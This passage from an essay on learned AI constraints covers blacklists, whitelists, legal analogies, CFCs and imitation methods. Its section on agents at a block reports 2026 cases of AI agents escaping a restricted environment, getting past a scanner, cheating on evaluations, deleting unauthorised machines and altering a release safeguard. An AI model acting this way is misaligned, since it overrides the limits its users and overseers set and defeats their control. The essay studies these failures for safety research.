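That outcome might be tolerable if the minimum were not very low. The second theorem gives the condition under which things can get as bad as you like. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u:

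{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

C(s) ≤ 0 means that state s is within the resource limit. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the set is compact for every u and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below. Without compactness, there is an incomplete goal that the robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

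Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation that meets the condition and mostly requires ordinary diminishing returns. Utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each attribute gives less utility per unit of resource as it grows, and the resources needed for each further unit of an attribute never fall close to zero.

The theorem is about goals, but one of the paper's remedies makes it relevant to prohibitions. If the robot must keep every attribute that its goal omits at its starting value, then with a suitable goal every gain in its score is a real gain. A blacklist holds only some of those attributes fixed. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is speed and its learned ban protects the flower bed, but nothing protects the patients' sleep. The proof still works with the flower bed held fixed, because it needs only one unprotected attribute, and the robot can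 still save minutes by disturbing the patients' sleep.

The other remedy is to let people change the goal as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case people should switch the robot off at once, since it might wreck something for a negligible gain. But if the robot is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices one thing without getting as much as it can of another, people can tell it to pursue the attributes that matter most at that moment, let it make a small change, and choose again. This works as long as the robot does not change the world faster than people can react. The programmers in the heroin story could also react in time until the last round, because they saw each plan before the AI acted on it.

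Many harms fall outside the theorem because they don't free any resources. A robot that never goes near the ward gains nothing by waking the patients. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy, which is a stand-in for human values that meets the required standard of agreement and still leads to disaster. But the proxy in the proof is an artificial construction, and the paper says the most natural proxies will probably be well aligned if the standard is strict. So although an incomplete ban can fail badly, the one a learner arrives at may be unlikely to.

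### How many gaps a good ban leaves

The chance of failure depends partly on how many harmful options score better than every harmless one, since the search will try these first. Suppose a learned ban catches any given harmful option with probability 0.99, and its mistakes on different options are independent. If there are n of these high-scoring harmful options, the chance that the ban catches all of them is 0.99ⁿ.

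| Harmful high-scoring options | Chance that the ban catches them all | Average number it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 5 |

A thorough search will find an option that the ban misses, so the middle column matters more to the hospital than the 99 per cent. To have a 0.99 chance of catching all 500 options, the ban could miss only about one option in 50,000. A more capable agent has a larger n, because it can do more things and think of more ways to do them. The same ban could work well on a robot that considers ten options and almost certainly fail on one that considers 500.

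Even these figures may be too favourable. A designer would usually measure the 99 per cent on options that resemble the training data. The search instead picks options that score highly and are not banned, and the ban may be least accurate for those options.

But the assumption of independence can also make the ban look much worse than it is. The corridor, the aisle and the treatment room all bring a cart within a few metres of a patient's bed. A learner that had acquired a ban on driving carts near patients would catch all three, and a learner that had misunderstood it would probably miss all three. Suppose the 500 options fall into five families of 100, and the ban catches or misses each family as a whole. The chance of catching everything is then:

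0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Both bans miss five options on average, so a test on randomly chosen options would give them the same expected accuracy. But the first leaves a gap more than 99 times in 100, and the second only about one time in 20. When the second ban fails, it lets through a hundred options at once, but a searching agent needs only one.

Anyone testing a learned ban would therefore do better to check whether its errors cluster, and how many separate families of harm there are, than to report a single accuracy figure. Errors in Chou and colleagues' slope rule would cluster, since one threshold covered every hillside on the map.

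### Designer drugs

Yudkowsky points out that people sometimes behave this way too. After a law forbids a profitable practice, people often replace it with a similar one that the law's wording just fails to cover. He grants that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for algorithms, but the trade in designer drugs at least shows how people looking for a way round a ban respond to different kinds of ban.

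In January 2009 Germany banned JWH-018, a synthetic cannabinoid in the herbal smoking mixtures that shops sold as "Spice". *Spice: A never ending story?* (Lindigkeit et al., 2009) reported that new products were flooding the market within four weeks. These contained JWH-073, which has a side chain one carbon atom shorter.

The European Union's drugs agency counted 24 new psychoactive substances in 2009, 41 in 2010, 73 in 2012 and 101 in 2014. Governments were banning individual drugs throughout this period. The United Kingdom, for example, banned mephedrone and related compounds in April 2010. The counts don't show how many of the new drugs were responses to bans, because online selling was also growing and nobody knows what would have appeared without the bans.

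Some legislators had already tried to describe whole families of drugs instead of naming individual molecules. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances that are substantially similar to certain banned drugs, but only if they are intended for human consumption. Sellers therefore labelled their packets as bath salts or plant food, "not for human consumption". The substitute here was a new label, because the law's requirement about intent was easier to get around than its requirement about similarity.

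China banned fentanyl-type opioids as a class in May 2019. Few new fentanyls have appeared in Europe since, as one would expect from a ban that covers the whole family. Nitazenes, a chemically different family of opioids, have replaced them among the new drugs that European countries report. Suppliers evidently wanted a strong opioid that was easy to make and sell, and fentanyls were only one way to get it.

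The United Kingdom went furthest by adopting a whitelist. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of anything psychoactive for human consumption unless the law exempts it, as it does alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly and that fewer people in the general population were using them. But supply had moved to street dealers, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

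The EU count also fell, to 51 new substances in 2017. Several countries had passed broader laws by then and China had tightened its controls on manufacturers, so the fall cannot be attributed to any single measure. The drug record suggests that wider bans reduce the supply of legal near-equivalents. It also shows people breaking the law when legal substitutes become scarce, which a robot cannot do if its planner rejects every forbidden action.

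### What AI agents do at a block

Developers and outside testers now publish results on what AI agents do when they meet an obstacle. These agents are language models that carry out a task by writing and running commands on a computer, often for hours.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, its instructions were to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions were to publish on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, a step on which earlier models had given up, and then published its results on the public site.

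In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got past the scanner and told the user so in its comments. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The post describes incidents without giving rates, so readers can't tell from it how common they were. Persistence did change the outcome, since the earlier models stopped when they faced the same restriction.

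METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallowed. Sol's detected rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR did not publish the rate, but it did publish the effect on its main measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

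| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

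OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that when a coding agent misbehaves, it is generally because the agent is eager to finish and reads its instructions permissively. The agent assumes that an action is allowed unless somebody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it, which means it treats its instructions as a blacklist.

It can do this even when the user has written something closer to a whitelist. One user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work, and stopped when the user objected. OpenAI found Sol took seriously unwanted actions like this more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates remained low.

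The next model did better than Sol on OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two in several situations where something blocks the agent.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits shortcut during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
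| Drew a serious flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |

The first three rows give the share of runs at the highest reasoning setting, without the released product's extra safeguards. OpenAI does not state the number of runs. A serious flag marks behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

Sol's figures range from about one in a thousand to nearly two in three, depending on the situation. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest security tasks, while the simulated coding tasks came from its employees' ordinary work. The 64 per cent comes mostly from low-stakes situations, but it is the closest match here to Yudkowsky's pattern, because the agent saw a barrier and looked for another way to reach the same goal. The 5 per cent is a weaker example because most of those runs repeated much the same command, and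 only 0.3 per cent of all runs exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up.

Astra is the more capable model, so its lower rates count against the idea that greater capability alone makes agents search harder for substitutes. They also suggest that training against some unwanted actions can reduce others. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across a range of tasks, and OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests only after the training had finished. Other models in the GPT-6 family improved less evenly. In a September rerun, GPT-6 Sol never tried the off-limits shortcut but improved only modestly on the warnings.

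In the simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still drew about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might still behave well because it recognises a test, since the exclusion removes only the awareness that the models put into words.

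Astra's remaining failures look familiar. A user asked it to add made-up accounts to a test workspace. It was denied access by the normal route, so it created the accounts by another route without asking. In another case, the user wanted an urgent software release from an unreviewed version of a project, but a safeguard allowed releases only from the main, reviewed version. Astra altered the safeguard to make an exception.

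### Silence and explicit bans

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, compared what an agent does when its instructions don't mention an action with what it does when they forbid it. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

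An explicit ban cut the rate from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This is a good result for written prohibitions, and it suggests that Astra made most of the 60 attacks because it took the lack of a ban as permission. In 81 per cent of cases, by UK AISI's count, Astra tried to ask the user before acting, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

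Telling agents when to ask for approval also helps. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software on tasks full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8 per cent of the tasks. A written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval reduced this to 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate fell from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

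### From written rules to learned constraints

Nearly all of these prohibitions were instructions, warnings or technical blocks, and none was a constraint that a learner had inferred from watching people. The incidents are evidence that capable agents will look for another route to a blocked goal, at least some of the time. We can learn little from them about how many such routes a learned constraint would leave open.

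These results also bear on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The agents found substitutes even though they do not maximise one explicit goal with a list of penalties attached, so abandoning that design is not enough to avoid the problem. But how often they did so varied so much with training and instructions that the behaviour can hardly be inevitable in every other design, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

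An agent trained with a learned constraint may be more prone to the problem than a language model. Astra left the off-limits shortcut alone even though nothing blocked it or warned against it, presumably because its training had taught it something about which targets a task covers. A policy trained only to maximise reward minus a learned cost has no such background, so wherever the cost is zero it takes the action that earns the most reward.

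The robot also gets no signal that would prompt it to stop. The automatic reviewer returned a message explaining the refusal, and an access error at least shows that somebody has restricted access. A learned cost function gives an unfamiliar action only a number, and if the number is low, the robot carries on.

UK AISI's test with instructions that didn't address the action is therefore the closest of these tests to a gap in a learned blacklist. The remedy was to add a line to the instructions. Designers of a learned constraint could also add a written rule, but they would have to think of it themselves.

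A direct test would be to train a robot under a constraint inferred from demonstrations, then give it new actions and count how often it used them to do what the demonstrators' own rules forbade. The experiments with Ant, Point and Doggo were a partial test. They changed the robot's body but did not move the forbidden areas and obstacles, and they gave no robot a new way to do the damage the constraint was meant to prevent.

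## Harms that no demonstrator had occasion to avoid

Legal and technical history provides a looser version of that test. People have often settled on a rule when they could act in only a few ways, then gained new abilities. Court records and scientific papers show what they did next.

The kitchen robot's inference about hot oil depended on the adults' ability, motive and knowledge. Each of these has been missing at some point in history. In 1791, when the United States adopted its constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, no officer could listen to a conversation from several streets away. Twentieth-century police could follow a suspect for four months, but rarely did because it was expensive. Millions of people used spray cans without knowing that the propellant would damage the ozone layer.

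### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule forbidding vehicles in a park to illustrate the general difficulty, an example he introduced in 1958 and developed in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". Everybody who knows the language agrees on the settled cases, but past usage does not decide the cases at the margin.

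Hart gave two reasons why the margin exists. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled their aims. When they banned vehicles from the park, they decided that quiet there mattered more than the convenience of drivers. Nobody had asked whether it also mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars, so somebody has to decide that when the case comes up.

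This makes the problem harder than it was for the hospital's drone, where a learner could at least ask the hospital whether it had a rule about flying. If Hart is right, the people who made a rule may have no answer about a new case until they have thought about it.

Hart also compared teaching by words with teaching by example. In his example, a father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. Hart thought that a general rule stated in words reduces this uncertainty but never removes it.

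### Listening without entering

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. An eighteenth-century officer who wanted somebody's private papers had to break in or force the owner to hand them over. After the telephone was invented, officers could also learn people's secrets by listening to their calls.

Roy Olmstead ran a large illegal liquor business in Seattle during Prohibition and took orders by phone. Federal officers tapped the lines in the street and in the basement of an office building, without trespassing on the defendants' property, and listened for nearly five months. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the government conceded that if the wiretapping was a search, it was unreasonable. The constitutional question for the U.S. Supreme Court was therefore whether the existing rule against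 unreasonable searches covered this new practice.

The Court ruled, five to four, that it did not. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the officers had entered no house, seized nothing, and only listened. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by law. Justice Brandeis, in dissent, argued that the framers had written about force because it was the only means a government then had. He saw no essential difference between a phone call and a sealed letter, which the amendment already protected. He wanted the amendment to cover every unjustified intrusion on privacy, whatever the means.

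A rule against entering houses and a rule against intruding on privacy forbade many of the same acts while officers usually had to enter a house to intrude. Wiretapping let officers intrude without entering, which broke only the second rule. The drone similarly exposed a difference between the two rule books that both fitted the couriers' behaviour.

The Court changed its mind 39 years later, in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth from which Charles Katz passed on gambling information. The Court held that this was a search even though the device did not penetrate the booth. Justice Harlan, who agreed, called the requirement of physical entry "bad physics as well as bad law". According to Teaching American History's *Katz v. US*, the Court has since explained that *Katz* added a privacy test to the trespass test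 rather than replacing it.

Justice Black's dissent in *Katz* gives a good reason not to treat every gap in a rule as an oversight. The framers of the Fourth Amendment could not have known about wiretaps, but they did know that people listened under windows. Black argued that a wiretap was only eavesdropping by telephone, and that the framers would have banned eavesdropping if they had wanted to. A learner faces the same difficulty when people have never forbidden something that resembles a new act, because they may have overlooked it or decided to allow it.

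### How far up a landowner's rights go

Old rules can also forbid too much. Under an ancient common-law maxim, whoever owned a piece of land also owned the space above it, without limit. When hardly anybody could go higher than a roof or a tree, everything landowners did was consistent both with this maxim and with a rule that ownership stopped at the height of the tallest chimney. The couriers' walks likewise could not determine the height of the box around the hospital's flower bed. Taken literally, the maxim would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses.

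Congress declared the air free in 1926, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, but low flights still caused disputes. From 1942, military aircraft passed over the Causby family's chicken farm in North Carolina at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house. About 150 frightened chickens died flying into the walls, and the family gave up the business.

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Court held that the old maxim had "no place in the modern world". It also held that the government takes a landowner's property, and must pay for it, if its flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The Court declined to set a specific height. Justice Black dissented here too, because he thought Congress should make these adjustments as air travel grew.

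So the Court kept part of the old rule but made it depend on the effect on the ground. A learner that extended the maxim to aircraft would have prohibited all flights. It could not have found the Court's compromise in the behaviour of earlier landowners, because the compromise weighs landowners' interests against those of air travel, which did not exist in their time.

### When cost does the work of a rule

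A machine can also make an old act take much less effort. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a television journalist and a press-freedom group wanted the FBI's criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. The FBI kept such records on more than 24 million people. Much of the information was already public, since anyone could look up a conviction at the relevant courthouse. An appeals court had therefore ruled that Medico's interest in privacy was minimal at best.

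The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between papers that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses and police stations throughout the country, and a computerised summary in one place. The government's lawyers called the protection that Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity".

If there are 3,000 courthouses and checking each one takes an hour, a complete search for one person's record takes about a year and a half of full-time work, which few curious neighbours would attempt. The time required protects people about as well as a ban would, although nobody has passed one. That protection disappears when a computer can do the search in a second.

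A learner would not have noticed this protection, because the expense fully explains why nobody compiled such records. Better-chosen errands could have revealed the hidden rule in the couriers' ward, but this case had no such rule to reveal, because hardly anybody had needed a rule about nationwide compilations before computers. A learner that recovered every rule people followed might still have learned nothing about such compilations.

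The Court faced the same problem in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating shop robberies in and around Detroit, the FBI obtained phone-company records that placed Timothy Carpenter's phone at 12,898 points over 127 days. Two officers watching him round the clock for that long would have worked about 6,100 hours between them. The Court quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Alito wrote that such long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Now the government could obtain the records "at practically no expense", for any phone user, and for up to five years into the past. The Court ruled that collecting them was a search and that police generally need a warrant for it.

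In 1983 the US Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper, since anybody could have watched the car on the public road. It left open how it would rule if round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen became possible. A single sighting of a person in the street was harmless enough, but thousands of them could reveal his religion, politics and love affairs.

A learned constraint that adds up the costs of single steps handles this badly, because if one sighting costs 0, 12,898 sightings also cost 0. A small positive cost would work better. At 0.0001 per sighting and with a limit of 1, a day's 101 sightings would use about a hundredth of the limit, while Carpenter's 12,898 would exceed it. But the designers would have to choose the 0.0001 themselves, because it could not be learned from the behaviour of officers who never came near the limit.

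Courts are still deciding how much location data police can obtain before it counts as a search. In *Carpenter*, the Court decided only that seven days of records were enough. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had asked Google which phones were near a bank robbery. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new question was whether a few hours of data were enough. The Court ruled that they were, and Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reports that Justice Kagan treated this as an easy extension of *Carpenter*. Courts can decide later cases faster once they have recognised what the difficulty of surveillance was protecting.

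Anthropic makes a similar argument about political power in its 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude. People who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other citizens, who could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI systems could remove this check by doing those people's work, and it wants Claude to refuse as they might have. A learner that observed only would-be dictators without helpers would see little sign of a rule against seizing power, because the lack of help had already stopped them.

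### Harmful habits as false evidence of safety

In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Many refrigerators at the time contained gases that could kill. The new gas was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), and manufacturers went on to use CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues, who had measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

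Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the hazard in a paper in *Nature* the following year. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the reaction unchanged and can repeat it, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. The stability that made the gas safe for Midgley to breathe also allowed it to reach the stratosphere.

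For more than 40 years, careful people released CFCs without hesitation. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have discarded any ban on releasing them, and Chou and colleagues' method would have counted the release as proven safe. A whitelist of things people did would also have included releasing CFCs.

Such behaviour misleads a learner more than an absence of behaviour would. Suppose a learner in 1970 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing the gas does serious harm. It also assumes that if the release were harmful, people would do it only one time in a hundred, and that otherwise they would always do it. Then it sees somebody use a spray can:

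P(harmful | somebody used it) = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.001

After watching one person use a spray can, the learner lowers its estimate of the chance of harm from one in ten to about one in a thousand. If it had never seen a spray can, its estimate would have stayed at one in ten, which was much closer to the truth. More observations make the error worse. After three users, a learner that treats each of them as an independent judge estimates the chance at about one in nine million, even though all three were ignorant of the same chemistry.

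A learner that knew people had no way to discover the harm would expect them to use the cans whether or not the gas was dangerous, so it would keep its estimate at 10 per cent. But if it assumed that people could never discover harms, no amount of ordinary behaviour would show it that anything was safe.

It seems more sensible to ask which harms people would have noticed. If CFCs had poisoned their users or caught fire, people would have noticed within days, so their widespread use was good evidence against those dangers but poor evidence against damage that would appear decades later and 20 km overhead. A learner could make this distinction only if it modelled how people notice each kind of harm, which the methods described so far do not do.

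Greater ability can help as well as hurt, since an agent that works out the chemistry for itself may foresee damage that its demonstrators could not. But that knowledge will not change what the agent does if its learned constraint puts no penalty on the release and its reward does not include ozone.

### What it took to extend the norms

One can reply that people did eventually extend their norms to these cases, and that many old norms needed no extension. Somebody who kills with a newly invented poison has committed murder, and no court has to rule on the poison first. A learner that had watched how people settle such questions might also apply old norms to new abilities.

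In the contested cases, however, people needed time.

| New or cheaper act | Starting point | Decision | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping a telephone | *Olmstead*, 1928 | *Katz*, 1967 | 39 |
| Flying bombers low over a farm | First flights, 1942 | *Causby*, 1946 | 4 |
| Obtaining a compiled criminal record | Lawsuit, 1979 | *Reporters Committee*, 1989 | 10 |
| Tracing a phone's past movements | Robbery arrests, 2011 | *Carpenter*, 2018 | 7 |
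| Releasing CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |

The number of harmful acts before a decision is roughly the daily rate multiplied by the delay in days. An agent that took a thousand such acts a day would take about 2.6 million during the seven years that the *Carpenter* case lasted. At that rate, harmful acts would accumulate too quickly for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which is to let people correct the goal as they go.

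People also had to notice a harm before they could object to it. The Causbys could see the bombers and their dead chickens, but Katz could not tell that the FBI was recording him. His case reached the courts because the government wanted to use the recordings at his trial. An agent that gathered information only to make better plans would have no reason to produce it in court, so the people it listened to might never find out.

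Secrecy sometimes fails. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. These scientists had measurements of the air from monitoring stations, so they did not have to rely on producers' reports. But someone had to know which gas to look for, and before 1974 there seemed to be little reason to look for CFCs.

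The damage also had to be at least partly repairable. The Court could overturn Katz's conviction and require payment for the flights over the Causbys' land, but FBI agents would still know what they had overheard. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over the Antarctic would return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly 80 years after the treaty. If chlorine had destroyed the layer within a few years, the treaty would have come too late.

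Finally, somebody needed the authority to decide, and others had to obey. In 1909 Washington State made it a crime to intercept telephone messages, but federal officers tapped Olmstead's lines there anyway, and in 1928 the Supreme Court allowed the evidence. Authorities can also decide wrongly. A learner that accepted the 1928 ruling would have kept a reading of the Fourth Amendment that the Court later abandoned.

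Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply this point to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a robot's reward to an employment contract, which can never cover everything that might happen. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks those terms, so they suggest building machines that can draw on the same norms and institutions. This should work well for vases, because people already agree about them, but it would have helped less with telephones in 1928, when the judges split five to four.

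An agent that acts first and lets people judge afterwards benefits from any delay in their judgment. The FBI agents in *Katz* took care to record only while Katz was in the booth and to avoid recording anyone else. The Court accepted that a judge could have authorised these recordings in advance, but it refused to approve them afterwards because the agents had set those limits themselves.

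## Permitting only what people have done

In *Katz*, the Supreme Court required permission before the recording. A whitelist learned from demonstrations requires permission before any action that people have not taken. Under this rule, the hospital's delivery robot would not enter the ward, fly the drone or turn on its radio, because no courier did these things. It would also avoid the service corridor that only its cart's pass can open, even though using it is harmless.

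Some constraint learners end up with this rule unintentionally, when nothing prevents them from forbidding every action that nobody took. Some researchers deliberately adopt a version of it, which lets them prove what it guarantees.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes CoCoRL, a method that keeps an agent within mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour. It does not need a nominal reward. The demonstrators may have had different goals, unknown to the learner, and may have pursued them badly, as long as they all obeyed the constraints.

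The method summarises each demonstrator by the averages of some chosen features, such as a courier's speed and distance from the corridor wall. Suppose one courier averages 4 km/h and 1 m, and another averages 6 km/h and 2 m.

| Robot's average speed and distance from the wall | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| 5 km/h and 1.5 m | Yes |
| 6 km/h and 1 m | No |
| 4 km/h and 2 m | No |

The robot may average 5 km/h and 1.5 m because it could do so by tossing a coin before each trip and copying one courier or the other. In general, it may follow a policy π if:

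f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λₖ f(πₖ), where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Here f(π) is the list of averages for a policy, and π₁ to πₖ are the demonstrators' policies. If we plot each demonstrator's averages as a point, the permitted points are those in the convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them all.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, provided that each true cost is a weighted sum of the features. A mixture's expected cost is then the weighted average of the demonstrators' expected costs. If the two couriers' expected costs are 0.02 and 0.04 and the limit is 0.05, an even mixture has an expected cost of 0.03. Any mixture of policies that respect a limit also respects it, so the learner does not need to infer the limits.

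The two forbidden combinations might really be against the hospital's rules. The hospital may want fast couriers to keep clear of opening doors, and slow ones to keep to the side so that others can pass. Both couriers would have obeyed such rules. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, some set of goals and rules would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. Without further assumptions, therefore, no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe.

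The guarantee also depends on the features. A robot that averages 5 km/h and 1.5 m while it transmits photographs of parcel labels is inside the hull, so this whitelist permits it. The designers could prevent this by using the occupancy measure as the features, with one entry for every pair of state and action. Transmitting would then have its own entry, which is zero for every courier and so for every mixture of couriers.

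### How far the mixtures reach

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the agent to replay what the experts did. They argue that it "cannot meaningfully generalize" and might do extremely badly on a new task.

They are largely right when there is one feature for every state-action pair. The reward is then also a weighted sum of the features, and a weighted sum always reaches its highest value at a corner of the hull. Every corner corresponds to one demonstrator's policy, so the agent can do no better on a new task than the most suitable of those policies. If the hospital opens a laboratory that no courier has visited, the robot cannot deliver there.

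Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on a ten-by-ten grid. When they changed the goals, it did exactly as well as a program that stored the demonstrated policies and chose the best of them. It did better only when the environment changed. After training on a grid where a fifth of moves were random, both methods were tested on a grid with no random moves, where only the stored policies broke the rules.

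Broader features gave a better result in a driving simulator. The learner saw cars turn left and right at a crossroads, then had to drive straight on. Its features included position, speed, heading, crashes and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward, while the stored policies did much worse. It probably succeeded because driving straight on can produce feature averages between those of left and right turns. When the program could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the crossroads and earned nothing.

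So Kim and colleagues' objection is too broad, but the features that let a whitelist generalise also weaken it. When those features include fewer details, more new behaviour, harmful or harmless, looks like a mixture of old behaviour.

### Making unfamiliar states unattractive

An agent could also be free to enter unfamiliar states but have little reason to. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state s belongs with the demonstrated ones. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, then replaces the task reward r with:

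φ(s) × r + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

In a familiar state, φ is close to 1 and the agent receives the usual reward. In an unfamiliar state, it receives almost no reward for the task and also receives a penalty, which is about 4.6 when φ is 0.01. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than a similar demonstrated one. An agent that leaves familiar states therefore has an incentive to return to them, which a list of permitted states would not provide.

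Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human runs of each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with an agent that ignored the constraints.

| Task | No constraint: cost, reward | SafeQIL: cost, reward | Human: cost, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49, 27.5 | 34, 5.3 | 0, 11.4 |
| Circling | 392, 58.8 | 29, 27.1 | 0, 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299, 19.5 | 70, −3.8 | 0, 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245, 1.5 | 57, −0.6 | 0, 7.5 |

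SafeQIL broke the rules less than the unconstrained agent in every task, but in three of the four it was less safe and less useful than the people it had learned from. The results also varied widely between the three training runs, especially in the button task.

The comparison with learned constraints was mixed. In the circling task, Liu, Luo and colleagues' method, which is based on Beta distributions, reduced the cost to 5 and earned nearly as much reward as SafeQIL. In the goal task, its cost was 63, higher than with no constraint.

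### Sampling from the better human actions

A robot that imitates the average courier will do the job no better than that courier. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a compromise by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

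Suppose couriers make 1,000 different trips equally often, and one of these trips wakes the whole ward. If waking the ward costs 1, the average human cost is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses among the ten fastest trips. If the harmful trip is one of the ten, its probability rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, but it cannot rise further. In general:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of human behaviour

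The bound holds because the quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take any given action. Here the bound is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, whereas a robot that always took the fastest trip might wake the ward every time.

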